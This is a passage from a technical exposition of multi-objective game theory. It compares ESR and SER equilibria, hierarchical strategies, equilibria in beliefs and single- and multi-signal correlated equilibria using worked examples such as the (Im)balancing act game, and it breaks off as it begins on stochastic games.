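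In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) place a related problem in the same complexity class, which they write ∃∀ℝ. They study players who forget their own earlier choices, such as a footballer who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, picks again just before the kick, and can score only if the two choices match. The payoff depends on products of the player's own probabilities, so it is nonlinear in them, as it is under SER. They prove that deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This hardness result does not automatically apply to SER, because a forgetful player can make several separate random choices, while a player in a one-shot game makes only one.

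## How the equilibria differ when players value outcomes or averages

Even when a game has equilibria under both ESR and SER, the two criteria may not share any. Röpke and colleagues prove this with a game in which both players receive the same vector (x, y) and have the same utility function,

u = 0.1x + max(0, x) × max(0, y).

The function assigns a little utility to the first objective and much more to having some of both. The table lists each vector and its utility.

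| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1: A** | (1, 0), worth 0.1 | (0, 1), worth 0 |
| **Player 1: B** | (0, 1), worth 0 | (−10, 0), worth −1 |

Under ESR, A is better than B whatever the other player does. A player who chooses it gets 0.1 instead of 0 against A, and 0 instead of −1 against B. So the only equilibrium is (A, A), where both players get 0.1.

Under SER, (A, A) is not stable. If player 2 always plays A and player 1 plays A with probability *p*, the average vector is (*p*, 1 − *p*), which is worth

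0.1*p* + *p*(1 − *p*) = 1.1*p* − *p*².

This is highest at *p* = 11/20, where both players get 0.3025. Player 2 has no reason to deviate. If it played A with probability *q*, the average vector would be (5.05*q* − 4.5, 0.55 − 0.1*q*), and its utility would rise with *q* up to *q* = 1. So it is an equilibrium for player 1 to mix with probabilities 11/20 and 9/20 while player 2 always plays A, and it is also an equilibrium with the roles reversed.

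Röpke and colleagues note that the game has at least these two equilibria under SER. There is exactly one more, in which both players play A with probability about 0.896 and get about 0.2. None of the three is an equilibrium under ESR, because in each at least one player sometimes plays B.

SER also creates a coordination problem that ESR players do not have. Only one player should mix, but the game does not determine which one. If both played A with probability 11/20, they would get (−10, 0) about a fifth of the time, and their utility would fall to about −0.17.

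The best choice can also differ between the criteria for a single agent. *AETDICE* (2026) describes an agent that chooses among three actions and whose utility is the sum of the logarithms of two objectives. Payoffs of (9, 1), (4, 4) and (1, 9) reproduce its figures. Under SER, the agent should mix the first and third actions evenly, because their average payoff is (5, 5), which has a utility of log 25. Under ESR, it should always take the second action, which has a utility of log 16, compared with log 9 for each of the others.

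### Pure equilibria

When every player uses a pure strategy, every play yields the same vector, so the ESR and SER values both equal that vector's utility. Röpke and colleagues use this to prove that every pure equilibrium under SER is also an equilibrium under ESR.

If a cell of the table is an equilibrium under SER, it is also an equilibrium under ESR. At an SER equilibrium, no player can gain by switching to another pure action. That comparison involves only single vectors, so it has the same result under ESR. A mixed deviation under ESR is worth the average of the pure deviations it contains, so it can't be worth more than the best of them, and no player gains from it either.

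The converse fails because, under SER, a mixed deviation can be worth more than any of the actions it mixes. Player 1 gains from such a deviation at (A, A). In the three-action game in the previous section, (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R) are all pure equilibria under ESR, but only (M, M) remains one under SER because player 2 can gain by mixing at the other two.

If all utilities are quasiconvex, the converse holds. A blend of vectors is then never worth more than the best vector in it, so if no pure deviation benefits a player, no mixed deviation does either. ESR and SER therefore have the same pure equilibria. The utility function in the A–B game is not quasiconvex, since (1, 0) is worth 0.1 and (0, 1) is worth 0, but their even blend is worth 0.3.

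*On Nash Equilibria for Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games*, a 2021 workshop paper by Röpke, Roijers and colleagues, had proved the converse only for convex utilities, using Jensen's inequality. The later theorem requires only quasiconvexity, which, like quasiconcavity, depends only on how a player ranks vectors. For example, log(1 + x² + y²) is not convex, but it ranks vectors exactly as the convex function x² + y² does, so it is quasiconvex and the later theorem covers it.

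The later theorem doesn't require continuity either, so unlike the existence theorem for SER, it covers a player who only wants at least 1 of the first objective. It doesn't cover a player who wants at least 1 of each objective, because that player would reject (2, 0) and (0, 2) but accept their average, (1, 1), which makes the player's utility not quasiconvex.

### An algorithm for finding them

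These results lead to a simple algorithm for games with quasiconvex utilities. It applies each player's utility function to every cell, which produces the trade-off game, and then keeps the cells where no player would gain by switching to another action. Röpke and colleagues show that the output contains every pure equilibrium, whether the players follow ESR, SER or a mixture of the two, so the analyst does not need to know which criterion each player follows.

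Extra objectives add work only in the first step, because each cell of the trade-off game has one number per player regardless of the number of objectives. For example, a game with four players and five actions each has 625 cells and 16 possible switches to check in each cell, which makes 10,000 comparisons for any number of objectives.

The same search is useful even if some utilities are not quasiconvex. Every pure equilibrium under SER is also one under ESR, so the search still finds all the pure SER equilibria, though it may also return false candidates. The analyst can then test each candidate against mixed deviations. In the three-action game, the search returns three cells and the test removes two.

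The algorithm can't find mixed equilibria, and an empty output does not mean the game has none. It also assumes that each combination of actions always produces the same vector. Röpke and colleagues stress that their results on pure equilibria no longer hold without this assumption.

Suppose a player with utility x² + y² chooses between two routes whose payoffs don't depend on the other players. One always yields (1.2, 1.2), which is worth 2.88. The other yields (0, 2) or (2, 0) with equal probability, depending on, say, the weather. Its ESR value is 4 and its SER value is 2. An ESR player therefore takes the uncertain route and an SER player takes the certain one, even though the utility is convex and neither player randomises.

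An analyst who knows each player's criterion can repair the method by filling each cell with the expected utility of its random payoff for an ESR player and the utility of the average payoff vector for an SER player. If the utilities are quasiconvex, a search of this new table once again finds every pure equilibrium. But the table now depends on which criterion each player follows, so one search no longer covers every combination of criteria.

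### What an analyst needs to know about a player

An increasing transformation of utility leaves every SER equilibrium in place but can change mixed equilibria under ESR, as the earlier examples with xy and (xy)³ showed. Pure equilibria under ESR stay the same because they depend only on how each player ranks the cells, and the transformation preserves that ranking.

For this reason, no change of scale can make the two criteria agree in the A–B game. Any function that ranks the vectors the same way still makes A the better action in both columns, so (A, A) remains the only equilibrium under ESR and is still unstable under SER. The criteria disagree because they average and value in different orders, and a designer can't remove this disagreement by measuring utility more carefully.

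The criteria also require different information from the user. Under ESR, the user's ranking of the three different vectors in the A–B game is enough to determine the equilibrium. But to compare mixed strategies under ESR, as many other games require, an analyst also needs to know the probability of (1, 0) at which the user is indifferent between a gamble over (1, 0) and (−10, 0) and receiving (0, 1) for certain. With the utility function above, that probability is about 91%.

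Under SER the analyst needs no such number, but the user's ranking has to include averages that no single play produces. The equilibrium depends on the user preferring an average of (0.55, 0.45) to (0.6, 0.4) and to every other mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The analyst therefore needs less precise information, but about many more vectors. SER is easier to apply if the user can readily compare long-run averages, and harder if the user has only thought about individual outcomes.

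### An athlete and an occasional runner

When players follow different criteria, the result can depend on who follows which one. In the shared gym, the athlete follows SER and the neighbour follows ESR. The table gives their payoffs as (cardiovascular health, strength), with the neighbour's vector first. Each does slightly worse when both want the same equipment.

| | Athlete: run | Athlete: lift |
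| --- | --- | --- |
| **Neighbour: run** | (4, 1); (4, 1) | (5, 1); (1, 4) |
| **Neighbour: lift** | (1, 4); (5, 1) | (1, 3); (1, 3) |

With a utility of x² + y, the neighbour always runs. If both players followed ESR, the athlete would be indifferent between the two activities, so any mixture of them would be part of an equilibrium. The neighbour's expected utility could range from 17, if the athlete always ran, to 26, if the athlete always lifted.

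Under SER, the athlete has a definite preference. Running with probability *p* gives an average of (1 + 3*p*, 4 − 3*p*), which is worth

(1 + 3*p*)(4 − 3*p*) = 4 + 9*p* − 9*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 1/2, where it equals 6.25. The athlete must therefore split evenly in equilibrium, which gives the neighbour an expected utility of 21.5. Röpke and colleagues point out that the athlete's best cell under ESR, running while the neighbour lifts, is worth only 5.

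Unlike in the A–B game, this equilibrium is also one of the many under ESR. The athlete, who cares about the average, prefers one of the mixtures that are equally good under ESR. The neighbour would always run under either criterion, because running is far better than lifting and x² + y is convex, so mixing can't improve on it.

### Who decides in the (Im)balancing act game

As the previous section showed, the (Im)balancing act game has an equilibrium only when player 1, who likes extremes, follows ESR. Switching only player 2, who likes balance, from SER to ESR does not create one.

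Suppose that player 1 follows ESR and player 2 follows SER. As before, L, M and R add 0, 1 and 2 to the second objective, and the objectives balance when the two players' additions sum to 2. Let *i* be the amount that player 1's action adds, *y* the average amount that player 2 adds and V the variance of player 2's amount. Player 1's expected utility from the action is

8 + 2(*i* + *y* − 2)² + 2V.

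V is the same for all three actions, so player 1's choice depends only on *y*. Player 1 prefers L if *y* is below 1 and R if *y* is above 1. If *y* is exactly 1, L and R are equally good, and so is any mixture of them.

Player 2 wants the average additions to sum to 2. If player 1 always played L, player 2 would always play R, but then *y* would be 2 and player 1 would prefer R. By symmetry, player 1 cannot always play R either. In equilibrium, *y* must therefore be 1 and player 1 must mix L and R evenly.

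Player 2 can reach an average of 1 in many ways. It can always play M, or it can play L and R equally often, with or without some M. It values only the average, so all of these are worth 4 to it. They are not all worth the same to player 1, who cares about single plays:

| Player 2's strategy | Vectors from single plays | u₁ | u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always M | (3, 1) or (1, 3) | 10 | 4 |
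| M half the time, L and R a quarter each | All five vectors in the game | 11 | 4 |
| L and R half each | (4, 0), (2, 2) or (0, 4) | 12 | 4 |

Moving from the first row to the last makes player 1 better off without making player 2 worse off. Player 2 has no reason of its own to make that move, so 10 and 4 is only one possible forecast. If player 2 also followed ESR, mixing L and R would lower its expected utility from 3 to 2, so it would always play M.

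The analyst needs an exact utility scale for player 1 but only a ranking for player 2. Cubing player 2's utility, which removed the equilibrium with M when both players followed ESR, changes nothing here. Changing player 1's scale can matter even if the order stays the same. If its utilities of 16, 10 and 8 became 16, 15 and 8, M would give player 1 an expected 15 when player 2 mixes L and R evenly, compared with 12 from L or R. The last row would then no longer be an equilibrium, but the first row still would.

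Player 1's criterion matters so much because of one pair of strategies, in which player 1 mixes L and R evenly and player 2 always plays M. M is a best reply for player 2 under either criterion, but player 1's mixture is a best reply only under ESR. Under SER, the lopsided outcomes cancel out in the average, so the mixture gives player 1 a utility of 8 instead of 10, and player 1 would do better not to mix.

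So the criterion of the player who dislikes mixing determines whether this game has an equilibrium. In the gym game, the athlete's taste for mixing determines which equilibrium occurs. In both games, the other player's criterion does not affect whether the strategies in question are stable.

### Players who care about both

A single player may also care about both single outcomes and averages. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of criterion reflects how soon a decision's effects are felt, and that one decision can have effects on several timescales. In its example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks involving toxic substances. A large dose can cause harm within a day, while smaller doses can accumulate and cause harm over a month or over years.

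In the example from Mertens and colleagues, the most toxic task exposes the most skilled worker to about 17.5 units a day and the other two workers to 28 and 56. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units a day and 400 units a month. The skilled worker should always do this task if only daily exposure matters, but the dose then adds up to about 525 units in a 30-day month, which can still do harm. Mertens and colleagues treat the monthly total as a case for ESR and the long-run average as a case for SER. They find that planning for each timescale separately gives different schedules, and that planning for all of them together gives another.

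The (Im)balancing act game shows what such a combination can do to an equilibrium. Suppose that player 1 gives weight *w* to its SER value and 1 − *w* to its ESR value. If player 2 plays M, then L or R alone is worth 10 to player 1, and an even mixture is worth

10(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 10 − 2*w*.

For any *w* above 0, player 1 strictly prefers a pure action, and the game has no equilibrium under either of player 2's criteria. But the incentive to deviate grows only gradually as *w* rises. At *w* = 0.05, player 1 can gain 0.1 by abandoning the even mixture, and player 2 can gain nothing by leaving M. A player who barely notices such a small gain might keep to the mixture.

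## Whether players randomise once or at every play

Under SER, player 1 of the (Im)balancing act game abandons the even mixture of L and R because drawing a new action at every play makes the lopsided outcomes cancel out. If player 1 instead tossed a coin once and kept playing the resulting action, player 2 would still not know which action to expect, but the average would stay lopsided. Every game with continuous utility functions has an equilibrium if players can make such one-time draws, but this result requires an assumption about how players value the draw itself.

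### Strategies drawn once

Röpke and colleagues introduce these draws in their article on single- and multi-objective games. A hierarchical strategy is a probability distribution over mixed strategies. The player draws one mixed strategy from it and then uses that strategy at every play. Suppose the players' independent draws produce the mixed strategies s = (s₁, …, sₙ) with probability μ(s). Player *i*'s expected utility is then

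Σ μ(s) uᵢ(Vᵢ(s)),

with an integral in place of the sum if infinitely many draws are possible. Within a period of play, the player values its average vector, as under SER. Across possible draws, it averages utilities, as under ESR.

In an example from the article, both players receive (3, 1) if their actions match and (1, 3) if they differ, and both have the utility function x² + y². Suppose player 2 always plays A. If player 1 chooses once between "always A" and "always B" with equal probability, its utility is 10 either way. If player 1 instead uses a mixed strategy, drawing A or B with equal probability at every play, its average payoff is (2, 2), which gives a utility of 8.

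A player who likes balance has the opposite preference and would rather randomise at every play. When the neighbour in the shared gym always runs, the athlete gets 6.25 by mixing running and lifting evenly over the season. Drawing one activity for the whole season gives only 4, whichever activity comes up.

Röpke and colleagues suggest that hierarchical strategies suit agents that must choose a strategy and cannot change it for some time. For example, each bidder might give one mixed strategy to an automated auctioneer, which then runs many rounds without further input from the bidders.

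### Translating between two kinds of game

The existence theorem for hierarchical strategies comes from continuous games, in which each player chooses from a closed and bounded set, which may be infinite, and payoffs vary continuously with the choices. The existence proof for quasiconcave utilities turned a multi-objective game under SER into a continuous game, and the same step works whenever utilities are continuous.

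To translate in the other direction, Röpke and colleagues match each player's convex strategy set with the set of probability distributions over a finite number of actions, so that nearby strategies match nearby distributions. They then use an "identity game", whose payoff vector records the players' actions. With two players and two actions each, both players receive (1, 0, 1, 0) if both choose A, and (1, 0, 0, 1) if player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses B. If player 1 plays A half the time and player 2 plays A a third of the time, the average vector is (1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3), which lists each player's probabilities of A and B. A suitable utility function can convert this list into the payoffs of the original game.

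One of their examples is a game in which the players choose numbers x and y between −1 and 1, and player 2 pays player 1 the amount

2xy² − x² − y.

Player 1's best choice is x = y², and player 2's is y = 1/(4x) if x is at least 1/4. Both conditions hold when x³ = 1/16, which gives x ≈ 0.397 and y ≈ 0.630. In the multi-objective version, each player has two actions that stand for −1 and 1, and randomises between them so that their average is the chosen number. Player 1 therefore plays the action for 1 with probability 0.698, and player 2 with probability 0.815.

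A pure strategy in the continuous game corresponds to a mixed strategy in the multi-objective game, and a mixed strategy in the continuous game corresponds to a hierarchical strategy. This correspondence preserves utilities, so it also preserves equilibria.

Altering a strategy set to make the translation possible can remove equilibria or create false ones. In a pricing game with two firms, prices can be any positive number, so Röpke and colleagues restrict them to a range. A range from 1 to 30 contains both of the game's equilibria, in which one firm charges about 2.17 and the other about 25.16. Raising the minimum to 4 removes both and creates an equilibrium that the original game doesn't have, in which each firm charges about 22.99.

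### Why an equilibrium exists

Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that every continuous game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Röpke and colleagues combine this result with their translation to prove that every multi-objective normal-form game with continuous utility functions has a hierarchical equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own hierarchical strategy.

The theorem holds for utility functions of any curvature, because a player's expected utility is linear in the probabilities of its own one-time draw. Any mixture of best responses is therefore also a best response. Nash's proof relies on this property, which fails under SER for players who prefer extremes. The theorem still requires utility to be continuous, so it does not cover threshold utilities.

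If every player's utility is convex, every Nash equilibrium of the trade-off game becomes a hierarchical equilibrium when the players draw their actions once, so an analyst can find a hierarchical equilibrium by solving the trade-off game. A player with convex utility never gains by mixing within a period, so it can draw a single action and keep to it. Every play in a period then gives the same payoff vector, and the expected utility over draws equals ESR.

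For example, the earlier two-action game in which both players have the utility x² + y² has no equilibrium under SER. But if each player tosses one fair coin and keeps to the result, each expects 2.5, as in the trade-off game. A player who instead mixed evenly within the period would get only 1.25.

### One draw in the (Im)balancing act game

Player 2's utility in the (Im)balancing act game is not convex, so the shortcut does not apply. As before, let x and y be the average amounts that players 1 and 2 add to the second objective, where L adds 0, M adds 1 and R adds 2. The utilities for a period are

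u₁ = 8 + 2(x + y − 2)² and u₂ = 4 − (x + y − 2)².

Suppose player 1 draws "always L" or "always R" with equal probability, so x is either 0 or 2. Player 2's expected utility is

4 − ½(y − 2)² − ½y² = 3 − (y − 1)².

This is highest at y = 1, which player 2 can reach by always playing M. Player 1's utility is then 8 + 2(x − 1)², which is highest at x = 0 and x = 2. Neither player can gain by changing its strategy, so this is a hierarchical equilibrium, with utilities of 10 and 3.

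For this to be an equilibrium, player 1 has to draw "always L" and "always R" with equal probability. If it drew "always L" with probability 3/4, player 2's best average would be y = 1.5, reached by mixing M and R equally. Player 1 would then get 12.5 from always playing R and 8.5 from always playing L, so it would no longer be willing to draw "always L". Under ESR, any probability of L from 1/4 to 3/4 gives an equilibrium, because mixing M and R doesn't help a player who cares about single plays.

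The equilibrium also depends on player 2's exact utility scale. If player 2's utility were (xy)³, where x and y are now the two objectives, always playing M would give it a utility of 27. Always playing R would give it 64 if player 1 drew L and 0 if player 1 drew R, for an expected utility of 32. Player 2 would therefore abandon M. In one equilibrium with this utility, each player draws "always L" or "always R" with equal probability.

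Cubing the utility would change nothing under ordinary SER. But if players randomise only once, an analyst again has to ask how a user compares gambles, this time over averages for a whole period.

### Periods of finite length

Hierarchical equilibria extend the earlier result that a finite block of plays always has an equilibrium if players can choose whole schedules at random. As the number of plays T grows, schedules can more closely match any given frequencies of L, M and R.

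The table gives player 1's expected utility over a block of T plays when player 2 always plays M. If player 1 draws L or R afresh at every play, the expected utility is 8 + 2/T. It approaches 8 as T grows, for the same reason that the commuter's average over independent trips approaches the SER value.

| Plays in the block | One draw for the whole block | A new draw at every play |
| --- | --- | --- |
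| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 8.02 |

For a single play, the two methods are identical. In a long block, player 1 loses almost 2 by drawing again each time.

Player 1 keeps this advantage only if player 2 cannot react during the block. If player 2 can see past actions and knows that player 1 keeps to its first action, player 2 can play M once, see that player 1 played L, and then play R until the end. In a block of 20 plays, the average payoff vector is then (2.05, 1.95), which is worth 8.005 to player 1 and 3.9975 to player 2. The automated auctioneer avoids this problem because the bidders cannot revise their strategies between rounds, whereas two agents that meet repeatedly and observe each other usually can.

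### A player who averages over its own draw

Even if nobody can react, player 1 might object to the draw. Before the coin lands, player 1's expected vector is (2, 2), the average of (3, 1) and (1, 3). A player who applies SER to everything that is still uncertain values this at 8 and would rather always play L, which it values at 10. In that case, the hierarchical equilibrium no longer exists.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the player cares about. If player 1 takes part in only one period, it receives only the lopsided average from that period, so it has little reason to count the action it did not draw. If it takes part in B periods, tosses a new coin for each and cares about the average over all of them, its expected utility is 8 + 2/B. With 100 periods, that is 8.02, the same as if it tossed a coin at each of 100 plays.

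One-time draws therefore help only if the player's satisfaction depends on each period separately. Using hierarchical strategies in effect means treating each period as an outcome and applying expected utility to it. Players must then satisfy the independence axiom for gambles over periods, but may violate it for gambles over single plays. A defender of SER who rejects expected utility at every level has no reason to accept hierarchical strategies.

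### Equilibrium without the independence axiom

A game can also lack a Nash equilibrium when each player has a single payoff, if the players violate the independence axiom, as in the earlier games between players who dislike variance.

According to *Equilibrium without Independence* (Crawford, 1990), experiments suggest that people may like or dislike randomising. In one experiment, subjects ranked two lotteries and a random mixture of them, and 45% of the observations were inconsistent with expected utility. Of these, 59% fitted a taste for mixing and 41% a dislike of it.

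Crawford points out that Nash's definition requires players to be as uncertain about their own actions as their opponents are, and he drops this requirement. In an *equilibrium in beliefs*, each player's belief about the other is a probability distribution over the other's best responses, given what the other believes. A player can therefore know its own action while its opponent is unsure of it.

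Crawford proves that every finite game with continuous preferences has an equilibrium in beliefs. The proof changes the players' preferences to make them quasiconcave, which means that a mixture of options is always at least as good as the worst option in it. A Nash equilibrium exists under the changed preferences, and its probabilities are the equilibrium beliefs in the original game. If the original preferences are already quasiconcave, equilibria in beliefs are the same as Nash equilibria.

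The proof covers SER with continuous utility. Crawford's players receive money, but he notes that vector outcomes only require reinterpreting their preferences. In the (Im)balancing act game, player 2 believes that player 1 is equally likely to play L or R, and player 1 believes that player 2 plays M. L and R are both best responses to M, so player 2's belief is reasonable even though player 1 would never randomise between them.

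Player 1's utility is again 10, but player 2 now expects 4 instead of the 3 it expects in the hierarchical equilibrium. Under Crawford's definition, player 2 applies its own preferences to its uncertainty about player 1, so under SER it values the average, (2, 2). But if player 1 keeps to one action, player 2 will receive an average of either (3, 1) or (1, 3), each worth 3.

Both 10 and 4 would be accurate if player 2 met a new opponent at every play, drawn from a population in which half always play L and half always play R. Player 2 would average (2, 2), while each opponent would always receive the same lopsided vector. If player 2 instead faced a single opponent who always played the same action, it would soon learn which action that was, and its belief would no longer be correct.

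Unlike a hierarchical equilibrium, an equilibrium in beliefs under SER depends only on how the players rank average vectors, so M remains a best response when player 2's utility is cubed. However, it requires the players' beliefs to be common knowledge, and it does not predict which best response a player will choose.

### When a player's own draw comes first

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, also restore equilibrium, by dropping the usual assumption that people reduce a lottery over lotteries to a single lottery by multiplying the probabilities. Without this assumption, it matters whether a player thinks of its own draw as coming before or after the opponent's.

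The players' preferences are still assumed to satisfy a separate condition, compound independence. This means that replacing a lottery inside a larger one with another the player likes equally well doesn't change how much the player likes the larger lottery. If both players think of themselves as moving first, this condition guarantees an equilibrium in every finite two-player game with continuous preferences.

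Under this assumption, player 1 is willing to toss a coin in the (Im)balancing act game. L and R are each worth 10 against M, so replacing R with L as one of the coin's results makes no difference. The coin toss is therefore also worth 10.

If player 1 thinks of itself as moving second, it evaluates its mixture separately against each action player 2 might have taken. Against M, the mixture averages (2, 2) and is worth 8. Dekel and colleagues give a game that has no equilibrium when players think this way. They also prove that a player who moves second has a convex set of best responses in every game only if it follows expected utility.

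A player who strictly prefers a coin toss to either of its results may want to toss again as soon as the coin lands. For this reason, an athlete who draws one activity at random for the whole season may want to abandon the result. If the athlete draws at every session instead, they can keep to the plan and the activities still balance over the season.

*Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (Phade and Anantharam, 2020) gives an example of this problem from cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people judge risk in which they may overweight small probabilities. Alice prefers a 34% chance of $20,000 to a 17% chance of $30,000. But she would most like a mixture of the two that gives her a 32% chance of $20,000 and a 1% chance of $30,000, because she overweights the 1%. To get this mixture, she has to choose the second gamble with probability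 1/17. If the second gamble is drawn, she will want to switch to the first.

Alice therefore needs a trusted person or a device to draw the action and carry it out without consulting her again. Phade and Anantharam call this a black-box strategy. They distinguish four kinds of equilibrium by whether players use fixed actions or black boxes, and by whether opponents know which action or box a player uses:

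| What a player uses | Opponents know it | Opponents are unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed action | May not exist | Always exists |
| A black box | May not exist | Always exists |

In one game without a black-box equilibrium, player 2 maximises expected utility and is willing to mix only if player 1 plays its second action with probability 0.5. But player 1's best probability for that action jumps from 0 to 0.996 as player 2's strategy changes, and never takes a value in between.

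Player 2's uncertainty about which box player 1 uses can fill this gap. If player 2 believes there is about a 50.2% chance that player 1 uses the box that plays the second action with probability 0.996, and that otherwise player 1 never plays it, then the overall probability of the second action is 0.5.

If each player's preferences are SER instead, a mixed strategy redrawn at every play corresponds to a black box. Applying the different concepts to the (Im)balancing act game gives these results, where player 2 always plays M in every equilibrium listed:

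| Concept | Probability that player 1 uses L rather than R | u₁, u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash equilibrium under SER | No equilibrium | |
| Hierarchical equilibrium | 1/2 | 10, 3 |
| Equilibrium in beliefs | 1/2 | 10, 4 |
| Both players think of themselves as moving first | 1/4 to 3/4 | 10, 3.75 to 4 |

The last row allows more probabilities because player 2 sees no benefit in mixing M with another action. At a probability of 3/4, for example, M and R are each worth 3.75 to player 2. Mixing them would bring the average back to (2, 2), but player 2 values the mixture at only 3.75 because it treats its own draw as coming first.

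### Signals that persist and signals that change

An outside device can also coordinate players by recommending actions, as in the game of Chicken. Under SER, players must then decide whether to average their payoffs over all the recommendations they might receive or only over the outcomes possible given the one they received.

Rădulescu and colleagues define a correlated equilibrium for each case. In a *single-signal* equilibrium, the recommendation persists even if the game repeats. Let σ be the probability distribution from which the device draws combinations of actions. For every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative aᵢ′,

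uᵢ(E[pᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ]) ≥ uᵢ(E[pᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) | aᵢ]),

where E[… | aᵢ] is the average over σ once player *i* knows its recommendation. They give the example of an electricity price that stays fixed for an hour or more, while households decide every ten minutes or so whether to run an appliance.

In a *multi-signal* equilibrium, the device draws new recommendations at every play, so the player averages over all of them. Let δᵢ be any rule that tells player *i* which action to take after each recommendation. The condition is

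uᵢ(Σₐ σ(a) pᵢ(a)) ≥ uᵢ(Σₐ σ(a) pᵢ(δᵢ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ)).

The article's main results are that a single-signal equilibrium can exist in a game without a Nash equilibrium, and that a multi-signal equilibrium need not exist. The (Im)balancing act game is the example for both.

A changing signal cannot create an equilibrium in this game. The average vector is (4 − x − y, x + y), where x and y are again the average amounts that the players add to the second objective, so coordinating the players' actions affects this vector only if it changes x or y. Each player can still choose its own average by ignoring its recommendations, so the proof that the game has no Nash equilibrium applies here too.

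### Testing the published signal

For the single-signal case, Rădulescu and colleagues propose a device that recommends (L, M) with probability 3/4 and (R, M) with probability 1/4. Player 1 has no reason to disobey, because L and R are its best responses to M.

Player 2 always receives the recommendation M, so it learns nothing about player 1's recommendation. The article compares M with L and R but not with mixtures of actions. Adding one mixture changes the result:

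| Player 2's response to M | Average vector | u₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L | (3.5, 0.5) | 1.75 |
| M | (2.5, 1.5) | 3.75 |
| R | (1.5, 2.5) | 3.75 |
| M and R, equally often | (2, 2) | 4 |

Player 2 can therefore gain 0.25 by mixing M and R. The signal satisfies the article's definition, which considers only switches to another single action, but it is not stable if players can mix. The article's definition of Nash equilibrium under SER also allows deviations to mixed strategies, so the comparison between the two concepts is uneven.

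*A Utility-Based Perspective on Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, 2020) repeats the example uncorrected, with the probabilities of L and R exchanged. Player 2 again gets 3.75 from M, but can now get 4 by mixing M and L equally.

Having the device recommend (L, M) and (R, M) with probability 1/2 each fixes the example. Obeying then gives player 2 an average of (2, 2), which has a utility of 4, the most player 2 can get in this game. Player 1 still gets 10. The theorem that a single-signal equilibrium can exist without a Nash equilibrium is therefore correct even if players can mix.

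This is also the only signal that both players obey when they can mix. Player 1 never obeys a recommendation of M, because L or R is always better. Player 2 can always restore balance by mixing, so it obeys only if the recommended action gives exactly (2, 2) on average. So if the device recommends L to player 2, player 1 must be certain to play R, and if it recommends R, player 1 must be certain to play L. If it recommends M, player 1 must be equally likely to play L or R.

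If the device sometimes recommends (L, R), then when player 1 is told to play L, player 2 will play either R or M, so player 1 would do better by playing R. The device can therefore never recommend (L, R) or, for the same reason, (R, L). Only (L, M) and (R, M) remain, with equal probabilities.

These values treat player 2 as averaging over both of player 1's recommendations. If the signal persists, player 2 will face only one of them, and its average payoffs will be (3, 1) or (1, 3), each with a utility of 3. Averaging those utilities instead does not change the result of the test. Player 2 expects 3 from M under either set of probabilities. It can get 3.25 by mixing M and R equally under the published probabilities, but it can't do better than 3 under equal probabilities.

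### Two more signals

The article also removes M from the game and proposes a signal that recommends each of the four remaining combinations with probability 1/4. Whichever action the signal recommends to player 2, player 2 expects player 1 to play L or R with equal probability. Player 2's expected payoffs are then (3, 1) from playing L and (1, 3) from playing R, each worth 3. Playing L and R with equal probability gives (2, 2), worth 4, so player 2 gains 1 by ignoring the signal and mixing.

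If players can mix, no signal in this two-action game is stable, whatever its probabilities. Because M is unavailable, player 2 would obey only if the device always recommended opposite actions, which give (2, 2). Player 1 would then get 8 by obeying and 16 by choosing the other action.

The article's third signal is for the three-action game with pure equilibria under ESR at (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R). It recommends (L, L) or (M, M) with probability 1/2 each, and the article presents it as an equilibrium whether the signal persists or changes between plays. If players can mix, it is an equilibrium only when the signal changes.

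When the signal persists, player 2 can gain by sometimes playing M when told to play L, just as it can at (L, L) without a signal. When the signal changes at every play, player 2 averages (4, 1) and (3, 2), which gives (3.5, 1.5), worth 5.25. If it now plays M with probability *t* when told to play L, its utility is

(21 − 2*t* − 3*t*²)/4,

which falls as *t* rises. The outcomes at (M, M) already supply enough of the second objective, so player 2 has no reason to seek more of it when told to play L. Its other deviations do not help either, and player 1 also does best by obeying.

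### Whether a persistent signal can always work

In 2020, Rădulescu and colleagues left open whether every game has a single-signal equilibrium under SER. The answer depends on whether a player can randomise its actions while its recommendation lasts.

If each player must keep to one action, a single-signal equilibrium always exists when utilities are continuous. The proof assumes that each player considers only single actions and believes that the others mix independently, and it counts any probability distribution over a player's best single actions as a best response. The sets of best responses are convex, so Kakutani's theorem gives a distribution for each player that puts positive probability only on that player's best single actions against the others' distributions. A device that draws each player's recommendation independently from these distributions satisfies the published definition.

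If players can mix, the two-action game is a counterexample. Allowing mixing is more natural for the electricity example, because a household that decides every ten minutes can run an appliance in some intervals and not in others while the price stays the same.

A device that can recommend mixed strategies avoids the problem. In the two-action game, it can pick L or R with equal probability, tell player 1 to play that action throughout, and tell player 2 to toss a fair coin at every play. Player 1 then gets 10 and player 2 averages (2, 2), worth 4, so neither gains by disobeying. This works in any finite game with continuous utilities, because the device can draw its recommendations from the best responses in one of Crawford's equilibria in beliefs.

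## Games that unfold over time

In all the games above, one play does not affect the next. But an athlete who runs hard today may be too tired to lift tomorrow. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, models this with states such as "rested" and "tired". When utility is nonlinear, adding states means that ESR players need to remember what they have already received, and that the standard proof that an equilibrium exists no longer works under SER.

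### States, policies and occupancy measures

A multi-objective stochastic game has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each player and a probability distribution over starting states. At each step, the players see the state s and choose a combination of actions a. Player *i* then receives a reward vector rᵢ(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives less weight to later rewards.

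A stationary policy chooses actions, possibly at random, using only the current state, while a policy with memory may also depend on what happened earlier. The occupancy measure of a set of policies is the discounted frequency of each pair of state and action:

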